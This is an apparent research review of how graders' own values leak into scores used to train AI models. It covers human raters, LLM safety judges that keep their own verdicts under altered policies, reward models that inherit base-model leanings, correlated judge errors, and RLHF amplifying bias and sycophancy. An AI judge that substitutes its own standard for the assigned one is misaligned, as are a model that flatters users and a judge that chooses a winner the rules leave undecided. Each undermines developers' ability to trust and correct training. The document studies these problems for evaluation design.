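Bar and Zussman (2012), in *Partisan Grading*, analysed 59,874 grades from an elite American university, using voter registration records to identify the professors' parties. Republican professors spread their grades more widely than Democrats. Republicans gave an A+ 8.0% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Democrats, and a C− or lower 6.2% of the time, compared with 4.0%. They also gave Black students lower grades relative to White students than Democrats did. Bar and Zussman decline to say which group of professors was biased, because they had no benchmark for what the grades should have been.

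The study can't show that professors marked down views they opposed, though it is sometimes relevant to arguments about political bias, because it has no information on students' opinions or what they wrote, and only 27 of the professors were Republicans. Bar and Zussman add that the wider spread could come from differences in students' course performance rather than from grading. A wider spread by itself isn't leakage, since it doesn't change the order of the answers. But it would matter to a developer who averages numerical scores, because a grader who uses more of the scale has more influence on the average.

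Studies that look at students' politics have mostly found little effect on grades. *(Why) Liberal Faculty Don’t Discriminate Against Conservative Students in Grading* (al-Gharbi, 2019) describes a study of more than 7,200 undergraduates in which liberals' grades were less than a tenth of a point higher, on a four-point scale, than those of conservatives with similar backgrounds and test scores. The effect on political work could be larger than this average. If one assignment in ten were political, and professors took half a point off conservatives' grades on those, the overall gap would be only 0.05 points.

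al-Gharbi thinks that instructors have little reason to penalize undergraduates for their views. They dislike arguing about grades, and they tend to put students' disagreement down to youth and inexperience. He thinks discrimination is more common against doctoral students and colleagues, whose views are harder to dismiss. It isn't clear which case a rater of AI answers resembles. She has no career at stake in the answer, but no student will come to her office to complain about the score either.

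Experiments can hold the quality of the work fixed. In one, Musgrave and Rom (2015) had instructors grade essays that strongly supported either the Republican or the Democratic Party, and the instructors knew each student's party. The study found no bias, according to *Do professors favor liberal students?* (Woodzicka, Boudreau and Hayne, 2024). This comes closest to a test of grader leakage, because graders could like or dislike the essays' political conclusions. Woodzicka and colleagues suspect that the students' politics were so obvious that instructors took special care to be fair. If so, the result is weak evidence about ordinary grading, but it would be encouraging for rater training, since it would mean that people can grade fairly when they know what to guard against.

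Woodzicka and colleagues tested a subtler cue. They showed 98 professors the same short essay, on whether university dining halls should open all day, with a photograph of its supposed author wearing either pink streaks in her hair and a nose ring or a bun and pearls. Professors judged the student with pink hair more liberal but did not rate her essay significantly more or less logical. The 25 conservative professors did rate the essay lower when she had pink hair (3.56 versus 4.17 on a six-point scale), but with so few people this could easily be chance. The professors also saw the student in pearls as politically moderate, not conservative, so the contrast was weak. Because an essay about dining halls has no political conclusion for a grader to disagree with, the experiment tests bias against a kind of student rather than bias against what she argues.

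### From argument quality to faithfulness

No one in these experiments scored how faithfully an answer followed a moral framework. The results make it likely that human raters' own values have some effect on such scores, but they don't show how large the effect is. There are reasons to expect both a smaller and a larger effect than in the political experiments.

The main reason to expect less bias here is that raters are answering a different question. People asked whether an argument is good may reasonably take this to mean whether it convinces them. A rater asked what an act utilitarian would say about the surgeon and the five patients can see that her own opinion isn't wanted, and she can mark an answer as faithful without agreeing that the surgeon should kill someone. She also often compares two answers that reach the same verdict, so her view of the verdict largely cancels out. She does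 need to know the framework well enough to recognise a good answer, and studies of partisans imitating one another test that skill more directly.

On the other hand, moral dilemmas tend to involve things people care about. If killing an innocent patient matters to most raters as much as a core political issue mattered to Velez and Liu's participants, the small gaps Velez and Liu found on peripheral issues are the wrong guide to the size of raters' bias.

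A vague standard could also make leakage worse, because a rater who can't tell from the instructions which answer is better has to decide on some other basis. An experiment on racial bias gives some support to this. In *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, Quinn (2022) had teachers assess one of two versions of a second-grader's essay, identical except for names suggesting a Black or a White child. According to The Hechinger Report, about 35% of teachers rated the favoured version at grade level or above, compared with about 30% for the other. Stereotypes seemed to have less influence when teachers had specific criteria in advance. Quinn also found no connection between the difference in grading and the teachers' measured racial attitudes, so asking raters about their attitudes may not be enough to find the biased ones. However, the experiment tested bias about the writer's race, and bias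 about an answer's conclusions may behave differently.

*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) is closer in one respect, since its raters differed in politics. Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Their party affected how they classified a comment's subject, which the study treats as a subjective judgment, but had no detectable effect on whether they thought the commenter was vaccinated or expressed regret. Judging regret surely takes some interpretation too, so subjectivity is at best part of the reason party affected one judgment and not the others.

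The same study shows why measuring agreement is not enough to check raters for bias. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters scored 0.51 on the subject of a comment, 0.45 on regret and 0.43 on vaccination. They agreed most on the one task where their politics made a difference. Overall agreement can be fairly high even when the remaining disagreements all favor the same side, and developers can detect this bias only by comparing groups of raters with different values.

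Even a much weaker pull than in the political experiments could affect training. If clear instructions and a precisely specified framework removed three-quarters of the belief effect that Deans-Browne and colleagues found in 2024, raters at opposite extremes would still differ by about half a point on a six-point scale. An answer that contradicted itself would usually still lose to a sound one, because soundness added 0.79 points in that study. But half a point would be enough to decide between the strict Kantian answer and Korsgaard's, when both are faithful to the framework and one of them gives up the friend.

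## AI judges and reward models told to apply a standard that is not their own

AI judges have default values too, and telling a judge to apply a different standard may not keep those values out of its scores. The best evidence comes from safety screening, where developers often give a judge a written policy and ask whether a request violates it. Researchers can change the policy and count how many verdicts change.

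### Safety judges with an altered policy

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested ten general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three specialised safety models as judges. Each judge read a user's request together with a safety policy and answered only "safe" or "unsafe". The policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. A request was unsafe if it was of high severity on any of these topics, so a neutral remark about the history of discrimination against women was safe.

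Human annotators had recorded the topic and severity of each request separately, so the researchers could change the policy and work out the new correct verdicts without collecting new labels. They wrote two altered policies. Under one, every mention of self-harm counted as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Under the other, any mention of the five topics counted as unsafe, even a question about where to find resources on self-harm.

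On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average under the altered policies, when they should have changed over 15%. Their accuracy, measured against those policies, fell by up to 15 percentage points.

Judges that were more steerable under one altered policy tended to be more steerable under the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65 across the three datasets. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Steerability had no reliable relationship with accuracy under the ordinary policy, so a developer who picks the judge that agrees best with human labels may still get one that adapts poorly to a different policy.

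However, Alloula and colleagues cite a study by Weng and colleagues in which some of the four judges adapted when the policy changed from strict to lenient. The 13 judges date from 2024 to March 2026, and newer models may do better.

### What the controls rule out

A judge might fail to apply a new policy because it can't follow unusual instructions or doesn't understand the policy. Alloula and colleagues ran several controls to separate these explanations from the influence of the judge's own standard.

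When judges were asked only whether each request was safe, without being given a policy, their accuracy against the usual policy stayed within about two percentage points of their accuracy with it. A judge's agreement with human labels under the usual policy is therefore no evidence that it applied the policy, because it would have given much the same verdicts without one. The same problem affects any check of a faithfulness judge that uses only cases where the framework and the judge's own values agree. For example, a judge that says a Kantian would refuse to torture a child for fun may be reporting its own view rather than Kant's.

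The next control was an absurd policy under which any mention of a ball sport was unsafe and everything else was safe. Most judges were more than 95% accurate on 240 texts about ball sports, other sports and unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis. They could therefore follow an arbitrary policy, even one that gave "unsafe" a completely new meaning. This rules out a general inability to follow instructions, but not difficulty with the altered safety policies in particular, because spotting a ball sport is easier than judging the severity of a request.

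The researchers also applied the ball-sports policy to the original safety data. None of those requests mentioned a sport, so all counted as safe under the policy. Most judges labeled them safe, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got between 15% and 45% wrong. Harmful content affected these judges' verdicts even though the policy did not concern harm.

The most informative control kept the altered definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and left out any mention of safety. Steerability more than doubled, but new labels shouldn't have helped if the judges had failed earlier because they misunderstood the definitions or the requests. Alloula and colleagues conclude that the judges' internal boundary between safe and unsafe is hard to move.

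Two details weaken this conclusion a little. First, the relabelled prompt described what belonged in each category topic by topic, while the original prompt was organised by severity level, so the layout changed along with the labels. Layout probably mattered little, since the two versions gave similar accuracy under the ordinary policy. Second, steerability counts changed verdicts whether or not the changes are correct. Relabelling made judges depart from their own standard more often, but it didn't guarantee that they applied the new one. Accuracy rose in eight of the ten comparisons that used an altered policy, in one case from 57.5% to 68.1% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, but in one comparison, which used the stricter policy, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%.

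Judges did use information in the prompt when they had no settled view of their own. When requests contained slang that had appeared after most of the models' training, a short definition improved the judges' scores by about a tenth. Irrelevant definitions made almost no difference.

### From safety policies to moral frameworks

Alloula and colleagues did not ask any judge to grade faithfulness to a moral framework. Extending their result to such grading takes several steps:

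1. When a written standard conflicts with a judge's own, the judge often gives the verdict that its own standard supports.
2. The conflict itself causes this, not a failure to understand the standard or to follow instructions.
3. AI judges have moral leanings, and assigned frameworks sometimes conflict with them.
4. Those leanings resist instructions about as strongly as safety verdicts do.
5. So a judge told to score faithfulness will tend to favour answers that are close to its own values.

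The first premise has support outside safety. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges graded answers to factual questions against a reference answer, which the researchers sometimes replaced with a different one. Judges often failed to apply a reference that contradicted what they had learned in training. When the replacement agreed with their knowledge, they applied it almost as accurately as the original. *Task Matters* (2025) reports a similar tendency in GPT-4o, based on a small check of 50 examples, and suggests on indirect evidence that the problem may be worse in stronger models. The pattern is therefore probably not specific to safety training.

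The controls support the second premise for safety policies. The premise is less certain for moral frameworks, because a judge may not know what a less familiar theory, such as Gauthier's contractarianism, implies. The third premise is well supported, since An and Du's small model leaned strongly towards virtue ethics before they retrained it, and developers deliberately give their models some moral values.

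The fourth premise is the weakest. Developers train models on many examples of harmful requests, and they want the models to stay cautious even when told not to, because an attacker would claim that the policy now permits the request. Developers usually don't train models to hold on to their moral leanings in this way, and even train assistants to argue for views on request. A judge may therefore set aside its own view more easily on whether a Kantian would lie than on whether sexual content is safe. Alloula and colleagues' explanation, that judges are most rigid where training has given them the firmest verdicts, supports this doubt about the premise.

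The wording of the task may also help. Under an altered safety policy, the judge has to apply the word "unsafe" to things it was not trained to call unsafe. A faithfulness judge only has to report that an act utilitarian would recommend killing a patient, without calling the killing right. This separates the score from the judge's own verdict, much as the labels "1" and "2" did. If the comparison holds, faithfulness judges should be more steerable than ordinary safety judges, though perhaps still not fully steerable, since the relabelled judges also changed fewer verdicts than they should have.

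A judge's own values may also affect its scores more in moral grading, because many moral dilemmas involve content that safety training covers. A judge that marks harmful requests as unsafe even when its assigned rule covers only ball sports might mark down a faithful utilitarian answer because it recommends killing someone.

A framework also leaves more open than a safety policy does. Alloula and colleagues' policies settled every verdict, but "a Kantian" could give either the strict answer about lying to the murderer or Korsgaard's. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested what judges do when their instructions don't settle the matter. Its rubrics listed separate criteria without saying which mattered more, so neither answer was the justified winner if each won on some criteria. Six open-weight judges, run without extended reasoning, reliably picked the justified winner when the rubric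 determined one, but they also picked a winner in between 9% and 81% of the 1,345 conflicts where it did not. A judge comparing the strict Kantian answer with Korsgaard's should likewise call a tie if both are equally faithful. If it picks one anyway, something other than the framework has decided the matter, though not necessarily the judge's moral values. Some judges in the study seemed to invent a rule that the answer meeting more criteria should win.

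Even a judge that understands a framework well might give too much weight to qualities other than faithfulness to it. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on attributes such as clarity and correctness. The judges often agreed about the attributes but chose different overall winners because they weighted the attributes differently. A judge could similarly recognise that one answer is more Kantian and still prefer the other because it is kinder. Asking for a separate faithfulness score would make this less likely.

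Developers therefore have good reason to check AI judges for leakage, but the argument gives no estimate of its size. The 5% and 15% figures describe how judges handled particular safety policies and should not be applied to moral frameworks.

### Values that reward models inherit

A reward model gives only a number, so a developer can't read its reasoning for signs of the wrong standard. Christian and colleagues investigated how much a reward model keeps the leanings of its base model, the language model it was built from, after being trained on human comparisons.

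Researchers tested ten leading reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored a list of words as answers to 54 versions of a question, half asking for the greatest thing ever in one word and half for the worst. Psychologists have sorted such words into agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships.

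When the question was about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. This suggests that the ranks reflect what the words mean, since a model that just favoured common words would favour them for both questions. The difference was moderate, and both groups included more communion words than agency words in their top ten. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

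The ten models came from several developers who had used different data, so the data, as well as the base model, could have caused the differences. To separate the two, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models' preferences was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Because a gap remained, the comparisons alone could not have determined the scores.

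More training data narrowed the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap became small at about 100,000. But a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama-based one at 106,000. Two existing reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, also differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method that preserves some of the base model's language ability, which may also have preserved its leanings.

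The base models showed the same split before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama and Gemma models gave to possible answers. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model leaned towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love", and the gap was generally wider for larger models.

Even perfectly fair human raters therefore do not guarantee a neutral reward model. The risk may be greater for faithfulness than for ordinary helpfulness, because raters must know the framework to judge faithfulness, and few developers are likely to collect 100,000 comparisons from people who do. A large general dataset might still reduce the leaning, since Christian and colleagues' data were not specific to moral frameworks.

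However, their test assigned no framework. It shows that reward models have default values and where some of them come from, but not that these values affect scores for faithfulness to an assigned framework. A reward model that scores "Love" highest as the greatest thing ever could, in principle, still give its highest score to a coldly utilitarian answer when the prompt asks for one.

### Telling a reward model whose view to take

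A reward model takes both the prompt and the answer as input, so a developer can try to assign it a standpoint in the prompt. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tried this with American demographic groups, using seven open reward models and multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Elle converted each reward model's scores for the possible answers into a distribution of opinions, then measured how closely it matched the answers of real people in a group.

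Elle added the group to the prompt in three ways. For women, one prompt contained a first-person description ("I was born as a female"), another an instruction to answer as if female, and a third a question about the respondent's sex with the answer filled in. If the reward models had followed these prompts, their preferred answers should have moved towards the group's answers.

The prompts had little effect on the reward models, with effect sizes of 0.086 for the description, 0.148 for the instruction and 0.064 for the question and answer. All three effects were statistically significant, but even very small effects can be significant when there are many comparisons. Most models matched the groups better without these prompts. On a separate test of stereotypes, the prompts made two reward models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely.

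These results may not hold for current reward models. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and several of the models were already old and small by then. The task also differs from grading faithfulness to a moral framework, because a group's survey answers don't follow from a set of principles. A reward model may be unable to predict how people with a particular income or education tend to answer, whereas Kant's position on lying is much better documented. If the comparisons used to train a reward model seldom assign a standpoint, the model also gets little training in adjusting its scores to one. Developers could change that by adding comparisons in which the better answer depends on the assigned standpoint.

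A reward model can have the inherited leanings that Christian and colleagues found without the weak steering that Elle found, or the reverse. Suppose a developer has two answers to the case of the wounded combatant, a Kantian one for sparing him and a utilitarian one for killing him. The reward model scores both answers twice, once under a prompt that asks for a Kantian answer and once under a prompt that asks for a utilitarian one. The table shows invented results, where a positive number means the answer for sparing him scored higher.

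| Reward model | Gap under the Kantian prompt | Gap under the utilitarian prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt, no leaning | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Follows the prompt, leans towards sparing | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Ignores the prompt, no leaning | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the prompt, leans towards sparing | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Half the difference between the two gaps measures how strongly the model responds to the framework, and half their sum measures its constant leaning. The second model picks the right answer both times, so a developer who checks only which answer wins would miss its leaning. The leaning would still matter when two utilitarian answers are close in faithfulness, and training could amplify it. The third model has no moral bias, but it is useless for grading faithfulness. The calculation assumes that the two answers fit their own frameworks equally well and are equally well written, because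 a better-written answer would also gain points under both prompts.

Christian and colleagues found evidence of a leaning, and Elle found evidence that reward models ignore the prompt. Together, these findings make the case in the fourth row a realistic worry for ordinary reward models, but neither study measured both properties on answers written from a moral framework.

### Why agreement among judges can hide a shared leaning

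Developers often choose an AI judge because it agrees with other judges, or they combine several judges and take the majority verdict. Both methods reduce random error. In the formula S = F + λA + e, averaging scores from many independent judges shrinks e, but it leaves λA unchanged if all the judges have the same values and the same λ.

Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) chose a judge in this way in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*. They told 20 language models that a user had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for the models' thoughts. The 14 religious categories, which included atheism and agnosticism, allowed 182 possible changes of faith. An AI judge then scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging the change) to 7 (strongly encouraging it).

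Israelsen and colleagues chose their judge from six models by comparing how closely each one's ratings matched those of the other five and how consistently it rated the same reply twice. GPT 5.4 had the best combined result. All six candidates were also among the 20 models under test. All 20 were more supportive of joining the Catholic Church than of leaving it, and more supportive of leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses than of joining them.

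If the six candidates had the same leanings when they judged, for instance reading a warning about the Jehovah's Witnesses as neutral information, their agreement would not have revealed them. The selection method would have penalised a judge without those leanings, because its scores would have differed from the rest. Whether this happened is unknown, since a model can favour a religion when it gives advice and still rate other models' advice fairly.

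Israelsen and colleagues also compared GPT 5.4 with six human raters on 28 replies. The two sets of ratings agreed closely, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so the judge measured encouragement reasonably well in general. But each reply concerned two religions, and a given religion appeared in only four replies on average, too few to show whether the judge rated replies about one religion more generously than replies about another. A smaller problem was that GPT 5.4 and the humans differed by 0.8 points on replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often suggested combining two faiths.

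The study does not show that any of these preferences are unjustified. Israelsen and colleagues point out that models may be responding to real differences between religions, such as how much commitment they demand. The judge also scored encouragement, not faithfulness. Still, a developer who needs a judge to score faithfulness to a Jehovah's Witness standpoint should not choose one only because it agrees with five models that all disfavour that religion.

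Choosing judges with different leanings doesn't necessarily remove bias from the scores. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges, which were the models its early results had placed furthest right, furthest left and near the centre. Their agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also gave them a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer as controls. The judges told these answers apart but did not place the balanced one at the centre of the scale. Measuring agreement alone would not have revealed this. The researchers could detect it because they had decided the balanced answer's correct score in advance, though deciding what counts as balanced also takes political judgment.

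Other researchers have measured how much AI judges' errors overlap. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel provides about as much information as this number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each judge was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Three such judges provide as much evidence as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent ones. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, even though they came from different companies.

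Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task closer to grading faithfulness. Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges like them could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together.

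Most of these errors probably have nothing to do with values. But Hossain and colleagues also tested the three leading models on a dataset of human preferences about safety, where value judgments matter more. The models matched the human labels only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Any departure from the human label counts as an error, so some of the shared errors may come from values that the models share but the annotators don't. The majority verdict of the three models matched the labels 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average single judge.

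A more varied panel provides more information. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open models to six leading ones, the panel provided as much information on the first dataset as 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. However, variety can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

### The missing direct test

A direct test for leakage would give an AI judge pairs of answers that are equally faithful to the assigned standard and differ only in how closely they match the judge's own values. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such study, though older work or journal articles may contain one. For now, the evidence for leakage in AI judges is indirect.

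*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) covers a closely related subject. Its AI scorer, GPT-OSS-120B, read each step of a model's moral reasoning and divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks. For example, it might give 40 points to deontology, 30 to utilitarianism, 20 to virtue ethics, 10 to contractualism and none to contractarianism. Its divisions had an average similarity of 0.859 to those of human annotators, where 1 means identical proportions. This is only modest evidence of agreement, because a scorer that always gave each framework 20 points would reach 0.82 against the example above. The test also measures how well the scorer identifies the frameworks a passage uses, and a judge could identify an argument as utilitarian but still score it too low for faithfulness because of its conclusion.

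*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) examined the beliefs of the models writing the arguments, not those of the judge. An AI judge compared pairs of arguments, one consistent with the writing model's prior beliefs and one against them. It tended to rate the argument against those beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The arguments in each pair also differed in content, so the judge may have recognised the better ones. But if the judge shared the writers' beliefs, it was favouring arguments it disagreed with, the opposite of what we would normally expect from leakage. A direct test should therefore allow for a negative λ.

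## How grader bias adds to the answering model's own bias

If graders' values do affect their scores, the harm depends on the leanings of the model being trained. A grader that favours merciful conclusions will do more harm to a model that already favours them than to one that leans the other way. The two leanings combine in the formula for the trained model, which multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by exp(β × reward). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's false belief, and parts of its analysis also apply to moral leanings.

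### The odds after training

Take again the two utilitarian answers about the wounded combatant, A for sparing him and B for killing him. Writing out the formula for each answer and dividing one by the other removes the constant Z, which is the same for both:

P_after(A) / P_after(B) = [P_before(A) / P_before(B)] × exp(β × (r_A − r_B))

The odds after training are the starting odds times a factor that depends only on β and the reward gap. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

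log-odds after = log-odds before + β × (r_A − r_B)

If answers A and B are equally faithful to the assigned standpoint, any initial preference the answering model has for A is answerer leakage, and any extra reward the grader gives A is grader leakage. The two therefore add in log-odds, so their effects on the odds multiply.

Suppose the answers are equally faithful, but the model's default values favour mercy, so it writes A three times as often as B. As before, raters choose A 60% of the time, a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β at 2, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5 squared, or 2.25, raising them from 3:1 to 6.75:1. When the model writes one of the two answers, it now writes A 87% of the time. The table compares this with the results when the model, the raters or both have no leaning.

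| | Raters have no leaning | Raters choose A 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model starts even | 1 to 1 (50%) | 2.25 to 1 (69%) |
| Model starts at 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 (75%) | 6.75 to 1 (87%) |

When the answering model already leans toward A, the raters' leaning cuts B's share almost in half, from 25% to 13%, even though B follows from utilitarianism just as well as A. In percentage points, the effect seems smaller than for the model that doesn't already lean (12 points instead of 19) because B starts with a smaller share.

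Fair raters would leave the model's ratio at 3 to 1, because they have no reason to reward either answer more. That ratio may be acceptable while the answers are equally faithful, since a writer may choose between two sound readings, but it becomes a problem when B is the better reading.

### When the less sympathetic answer is more faithful

Now suppose B follows more closely from utilitarianism than A does. To make the model equally likely to give A or B after one round, B needs a reward advantage of ln 3 divided by 2, or about 0.55. If graders' own values don't affect their scores, this means they must prefer B 63% of the time. If their values do affect their scores, B must also make up the 0.41 that A gains from their sympathy. B then needs an advantage in faithfulness of about 0.95, large enough that unbiased graders would prefer it 72% of the time.

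The developer sees the same votes in both cases. Leakage lowers a true preference of 72% to a recorded 63%, so the developer can't tell from the votes how much more faithful B is.

If unbiased raters would prefer B only 63% of the time, leaking raters choose it 54% of the time, and the trained model still writes A, the less faithful answer, in 69% of cases. When the two answers differ less in faithfulness, training moves the model in the wrong direction. If unbiased raters would choose B 55% of the time, leaking raters choose A 55% of the time, and the odds of the model writing A rise from 3:1 to about 4.5:1.

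Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. The change subtracts a penalty from answers that agree with the user. In the example with two equally faithful answers, a corresponding penalty of 0.41 on A would keep the model at its starting ratio of 3 to 1. The penalty suits sycophancy because they apply it only where the user's belief is false, so agreeing is always a mistake. But a merciful answer is sometimes the more faithful one, and a penalty that held A at its starting share would then cancel a justified gain.

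### Repeated rounds

Developers often train a model, collect new comparisons and train it again. If the second round starts from the trained model and the raters still choose A 60% of the time, the odds grow by another factor of 2.25, to about 15 to 1, or 94%. A third round raises them to 34 to 1, or 97%, even though the raters are no more biased than before. Two rounds with β at 2 have the same effect as one round with β at 4, so each new round lets the model move further from where it began.

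If the developer instead restarts from the original model each time, the same raters take it to 6.75 to 1 and no further. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast. Small models were given a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then trained repeatedly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. The traits grew stronger under a wide range of settings when each round continued from the latest model, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original.

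These comparisons always favoured the latest model, a stronger push than a 60–40 split among raters, and the traits were not moral views. The experiment still suggests that the comparisons matter more than simply reusing a model's output. When models only imitated their predecessors' documents, just 12 of 270 runs showed amplification.

Graders biased in the opposite direction from the model would not correct its bias for long. If the raters in the example chose B 60% of the time, one round would reduce the odds of A over B from 3:1 to 1.33:1, which is close to even. A second round would overshoot, reducing A's share to 37% even though both answers are equally faithful.

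### Amplification in experiments

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how much training exaggerates an imbalance in its data. They used survey questions on which two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varied the proportion in steps of 10%, and compared several training methods.

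On questions that the training data covered, the models' answers were more one-sided than the data by an average of 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points, depending on the model and the pair of groups. On other questions, the models moved in the same direction, but in eight of nine cases their answers were less one-sided than the data. A leaning learned from utilitarian answers about soldiers might therefore spread in a weaker form to utilitarian answers about surgeons.

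Part of this amplification arises because Liu and colleagues recorded only the model's most likely answer, so a model that gave one option a 60% probability counted as choosing it every time. When they used the full probabilities, the amplification was smaller but did not disappear. Training the models to reason before answering kept their answers close to the proportions in the data. This is encouraging for answers from a moral framework, which usually include an argument, though the models in the study still only had to choose an option at the end.

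Their results for DPO also fit the formula's account of starting bias. When a model already favoured one group, further DPO on balanced data left that preference almost unchanged, just as fair raters leave the example at 3 to 1. DPO removed a strong preference only when a clear majority of answers in the data came from the other group. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, worked much better. It removed the preference, however strong, when each group supplied between 40% and 60% of the answers. A developer who discovers such a preference may therefore do better to retrain the model on balanced examples than to collect more comparisons.

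Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of the change. For each question where a user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

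Neither experiment involved an assigned moral framework. Liu and colleagues themselves set the imbalance in the data, and Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with the user, not the grader. Shapira and colleagues point out that agreement with the user and agreement with the grader can overlap, because a rater who shares a user's mistake may reward a reply for matching her own belief.

### Where real training departs from the formula

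The example's figures assume that training reaches its optimum. Some methods, like that of De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, learn only from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same prompt. If the group has eight answers and the model writes A 75% of the time, all eight will be A on about 10% of prompts. That share rises to 33% if the model writes A 87% of the time, and to 60% if it writes A 94% of the time. On those prompts, even a perfectly fair grader has no B to reward. The drift may therefore be slower than the formula predicts, but it also becomes harder to reverse. Liu and colleagues saw something similar with a method of this type. For some models with a strong starting preference, no mixture of answers restored the balance.

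The example also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models that score or compare answers, using answer pairs designed to isolate features that bias these models. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. A reward model's leaning could therefore be larger or smaller than its raters'.

The graders' bias may also be stronger for some dilemmas than for others, and real answers vary far more than A and B do. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong training, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. For example, nine in ten answers for sparing the man might score 0.2 below every answer for killing him, while the tenth, an unusually moving one, scores 0.9 above. The sparing answers would then score 0.09 lower on average. With β at 0.5, training reduces their odds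 by about 3%. With β at 2, it raises them by about 21%, because the model learns to write the moving answer much more often. A developer who compares only average scores would miss this increase.

### More raters with the same leaning

Adding more human raters, like adding more AI judges, reduces random error but not a bias the raters share. With 100 independent raters, the margin of error around the 60% vote for A is about ten percentage points, so the developer could almost dismiss the result as chance. With 10,000 raters, the margin is about one point, but the estimate is still around 60%, whereas unbiased raters would split 50-50 between equally faithful answers. The reward model therefore learns the shared bias more reliably.

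Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same argument about working conditions. They suggest that lasting stress may change which answers raters prefer, though they offer no data on whether this happens. If stress pushes most raters in the same direction, averaging their ratings won't remove its effect, even when they work alone and their errors are independent.

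Some common quality checks could make a shared leaning worse. If a developer drops raters who often disagree with the majority, those who chose B are the most likely to be removed, and A's share of the vote rises above 60%. Raters with different values could change the average, but only if the developer recruits them and keeps their votes.

### When the grader and the answering model are related

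A grader's leaning may reinforce the model's on one topic and oppose it on another, so the overall result depends on how often the two agree. Suppose the model favours one answer 3 to 1 (75%) on every topic, and the grader's leaning is always as strong as in the example. If the two leanings are unrelated, they agree on about half the topics, where the model's favoured answer rises to 87%, and conflict on the rest, where it falls to 57%. The average is 72%, slightly below the original 75%. If the leanings always agree, the favoured answer ends at 87% on every topic.

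The grader and the answering model are more likely to share a leaning when they come from the same model family, since such models usually share much of their training data. Christian and colleagues found that a reward model also keeps some of its base model's leanings, so a grader and an answering model built from the same base could have the same bias.

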